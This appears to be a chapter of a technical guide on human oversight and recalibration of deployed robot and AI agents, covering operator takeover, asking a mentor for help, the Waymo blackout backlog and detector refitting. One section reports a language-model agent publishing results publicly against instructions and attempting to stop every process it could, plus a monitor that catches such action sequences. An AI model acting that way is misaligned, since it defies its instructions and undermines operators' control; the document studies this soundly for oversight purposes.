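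People can also decide when to step in, and their corrections can become training data. In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, Moletta, Welle and colleagues (2025) had an operator stand by while a robot arm worked. The operator pressed a trigger to take control immediately, guided the arm out of trouble and released it. The system saved the correction and the moments before it, and the team retrained the policy on these segments together with the original demonstrations.

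A policy trained on 40 full demonstrations put a pen in a box in 60% of trials with a camera on the arm. A policy trained on 20 full demonstrations and 20 corrections succeeded in all ten trials. In a rice-scooping task, the set with corrections took 46% less time to record than a set with the same number of full demonstrations, and the resulting policy moved more rice. Each result comes from ten trials, and the policies learned by imitation, without RL.

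Moletta and colleagues also tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could show when an operator should take over. In one rice-scooping trial, the distance peaked when the spoon left the target bowl and the arm got stuck. However, it also peaked when the arm stopped abruptly and shook the camera. The distance didn't explain the difference between two strong policies either. It could be used to draw an operator's attention to a robot, but it would need the same testing as any other alarm before it replaced the operator's decision.

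### Avoiding catastrophe by asking

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study whether an agent can gradually stop asking questions without causing irreparable harm. At each step $t$, the agent receives an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who demonstrates the action they think is right. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and the agent never observes it.

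The probability of surviving all $T$ steps is the product of the payoffs, so small risks accumulate. If each delivery avoids disaster with probability 0.9999, a day of 4,000 deliveries does so with a probability of only 67%. The agent's regret is the difference between the mentor's chance of survival and its own:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

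where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $y_t$ is the agent's choice. The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps with a question to approach zero as $T$ grows.

To learn anything from the answers, the agent has to apply them to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalisation:

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

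for some constant $L$. If the mentor's advice was for a similar input $x'$, following it in $x$ adds little risk. For example, advice on braking with a 30 kg box should be nearly right for a 31 kg box.

This assumption isn't enough. Suppose the inputs fall into many small sections, and the right action in one reveals nothing about the others. An agent that rarely asks will never have asked in most sections, so it has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over many steps disaster becomes almost certain, even if the mentor would have avoided it every time. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent whose rate of questions goes to zero can face such a worst case.

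Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result by also assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning. Their algorithm weights the candidate policies by how well they match the mentor's answers, and it occasionally queries the mentor at random so that it can update the weights. It also queries the mentor whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the proposed action. They note that an OOD detector's score could replace this distance, so the monitor could trigger these queries.

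The guarantee may take a very long time to become useful. For an input of $n$ numbers, the upper bound on the share of steps at which the agent asks a question shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. With ten numbers, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is still 68% after one day of the fleet's operation, or 12 million steps. It falls to 1% only after $10^{84}$ steps. A real agent might ask far less often than this worst case, but the theory doesn't show how many people are needed to answer its questions.

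The mentor in the model also answers at once, but a warehouse operator may be busy. If the mentor gives bad advice because nobody knows how heavy the box is, an agent that matches the mentor will make the same mistakes. The theory compares the agent with the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, although a robot's actions change its later inputs. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues left the extension to MDPs with irreversible actions and only one attempt as an open problem.

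### When a whole fleet asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

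In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo counted 829 of its vehicles between noon and 11 p.m. in the area affected by San Francisco's December power outage, and said that they wait for a remote worker to answer. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, uses company data that city officials cited to report nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, which is almost two per vehicle.

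Some of the stopped cars got in the way of emergency services. A Waymo representative told the regulator of a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Comments by San Francisco's emergency agencies mention three events that directly affected the fire department's response. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that emergency staff were on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case. The surge in requests from the cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

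These accounts give no reason to call the event an RL failure. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

The problem may have been the spike in requests rather than the average workload. Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If each of the 7,000 crossings had led to a request, and the requests had been spread evenly over 11 hours, there would have been about 11 a minute, enough to keep 11 people busy at one minute each. But the Voice of San Francisco reports testimony from a Waymo manager that the cars had few problems early on and that the difficulties grew as the outage lasted into the evening. The normal workload is hard to judge from outside. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote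 helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often remote staff intervene.

A warehouse that staffs for the average would have the same weakness. Suppose a new floor coating makes 50 robots call for help within a minute. Two operators who spend three minutes on each call would need 75 minutes to answer them all. If the software groups the calls by place and likely cause, an operator can make one decision for all 50, such as letting them continue at low speed. The warehouse should also stop sending out robots once the queue passes a set length, and keep a separate line for anyone who needs a robot moved urgently.

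Waymo paused its service, instructed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It also began sending them information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests for human checks, but with fewer checks, the company has to establish that the crossings the cars make alone are safe.

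### Pausing a long-running model

An operator may also have to withdraw an agent from service and decide when it can return. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes this for a language-model agent that works on its own for long periods. During limited internal use, the agent took unwanted actions that earlier tests hadn't revealed, and OpenAI paused access. In one case, the agent published its results on a public website despite instructions to post them only on an internal channel.

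It then built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because actions that each look acceptable can together lead to something the user wouldn't approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect the run and let it continue if the alarm was false.

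Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. By 20 July, several weeks after access resumed, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

The sequence of pausing, learning from the incidents, testing and returning with limited access is a sound model for the warehouse, but the evidence for this monitor is thin. OpenAI gave no detection rate or false alarm rate, and the replays came from known incidents, so they can't show how well the monitor handles new ones. The severity ratings are also questionable. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. A rating should consider what an action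 could have done as well as what happened.

### From the alarm back to full service

For a warehouse robot, the return to service could follow six steps:

1. Diagnose the cause. A technician can send a healthy robot along the same route and the affected robot along another. If only the affected robot raises alarms, the fault is probably in the robot. If both raise them in the same aisle, the aisle has probably changed. When a policy has learned from demonstrations, the method in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* can trace a failure to the demonstrations that influenced it most.
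2. Label the run as a fault, a harmless change, a false alarm or unknown, and note when the problem began. "Unknown" is better than a guess, because these labels later determine which runs count as normal.
3. Repair the robot or retrain the policy. Worn brakes need replacing. Retraining the policy to brake earlier would only hide the wear. A permanent new floor, on the other hand, may justify retraining.
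4. Recalibrate the detector, and refit it to new runs if the policy has changed.
5. Test the whole system again with the staged faults, the stopping test and a reconstruction of the original incident. Gao and colleagues stress that a retrained model needs validation before release, and that releasing it doesn't yet put it in control of a robot.
6. Resume in stages, with a written rule for going back to the previous version.

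Small stages limit the harm from a bad update, but they reveal only frequent problems. Suppose the new policy causes a serious failure in one run out of 1,000:

| Stage | Runs | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| One robot for a day | 20 | 2% |
| Ten robots for a week | 1,400 | 75% |
| Whole fleet for a day | 4,000 | 98% |

A single day with one robot can therefore rule out only large errors. Ten robots also complete the 99 runs needed to set a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate in half a day, while one robot takes five days. Until the team has those runs, the alarm threshold is provisional, and a person should watch the robots directly.

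### Adapting without rewards

Engineers can also let the policy adjust itself after deployment, and Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020) describe a way to do this without rewards in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*. Their policy network has an encoder, which turns camera images into features, and a second part that chooses actions from those features. During training, they add a third part that uses the features before and after a step to predict which action the robot took. The correct answer is always available because the robot itself commanded the action.

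After deployment, the encoder keeps learning from the prediction task, while the part of the policy that chooses actions stays fixed. If the lighting changes, the encoder can learn to turn the new images into features that the fixed part can still use. The method improved performance in 31 of 36 test environments.

But better predictions don't necessarily lead to better driving. Suppose a dragging wheel makes the robot drift left whenever the policy steers straight. The encoder could reduce its prediction error by representing a slight left turn as straight driving. The policy would then be less likely to correct the drift, and a detector that uses those features might stop reacting to it.

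Changes in the runs are harder to interpret once the policy is no longer frozen, so adaptation best suits changes that the operator has declared harmless, such as new paint or lighting. The team should keep the original policy for comparison, and the detector should read the raw sensors.

### Keeping faults out of the normal data

The specification requires a stopping test before each refit because an updated detector can learn to treat slow wear as normal, even if the policy never changes. Suppose wear lengthens a robot's stopping distance by 1% a month and the detector reacts only to changes of at least 3%. With monthly refits and no stopping test, the detector never raises an alarm, but after two years the stopping distance is 27% longer, which exceeds the urgent limit of 25%.

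Mislabelled alarms cause the same problem faster. Engineers may want to add runs with dismissed alarms to the normal data so that the detector stops flagging runs like them. But if a tired operator dismissed a real fault, the detector learns to accept that fault. With 999 calibration runs and a target false alarm rate of 0.5%, the threshold is the fifth-highest score, so just five high-scoring faulty runs among them can raise it to the level of a fault.

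New normal data should come from a random sample of runs that someone has checked, plus staged examples of rare normal events. Runs with an unexplained alarm should be left out, as should runs in which a person took control, because those show the person's behaviour. Before installing the refitted detector, the team should run it on the recordings of all earlier confirmed faults. If it misses a fault that the old version caught, the team has to find out which new runs caused the change.
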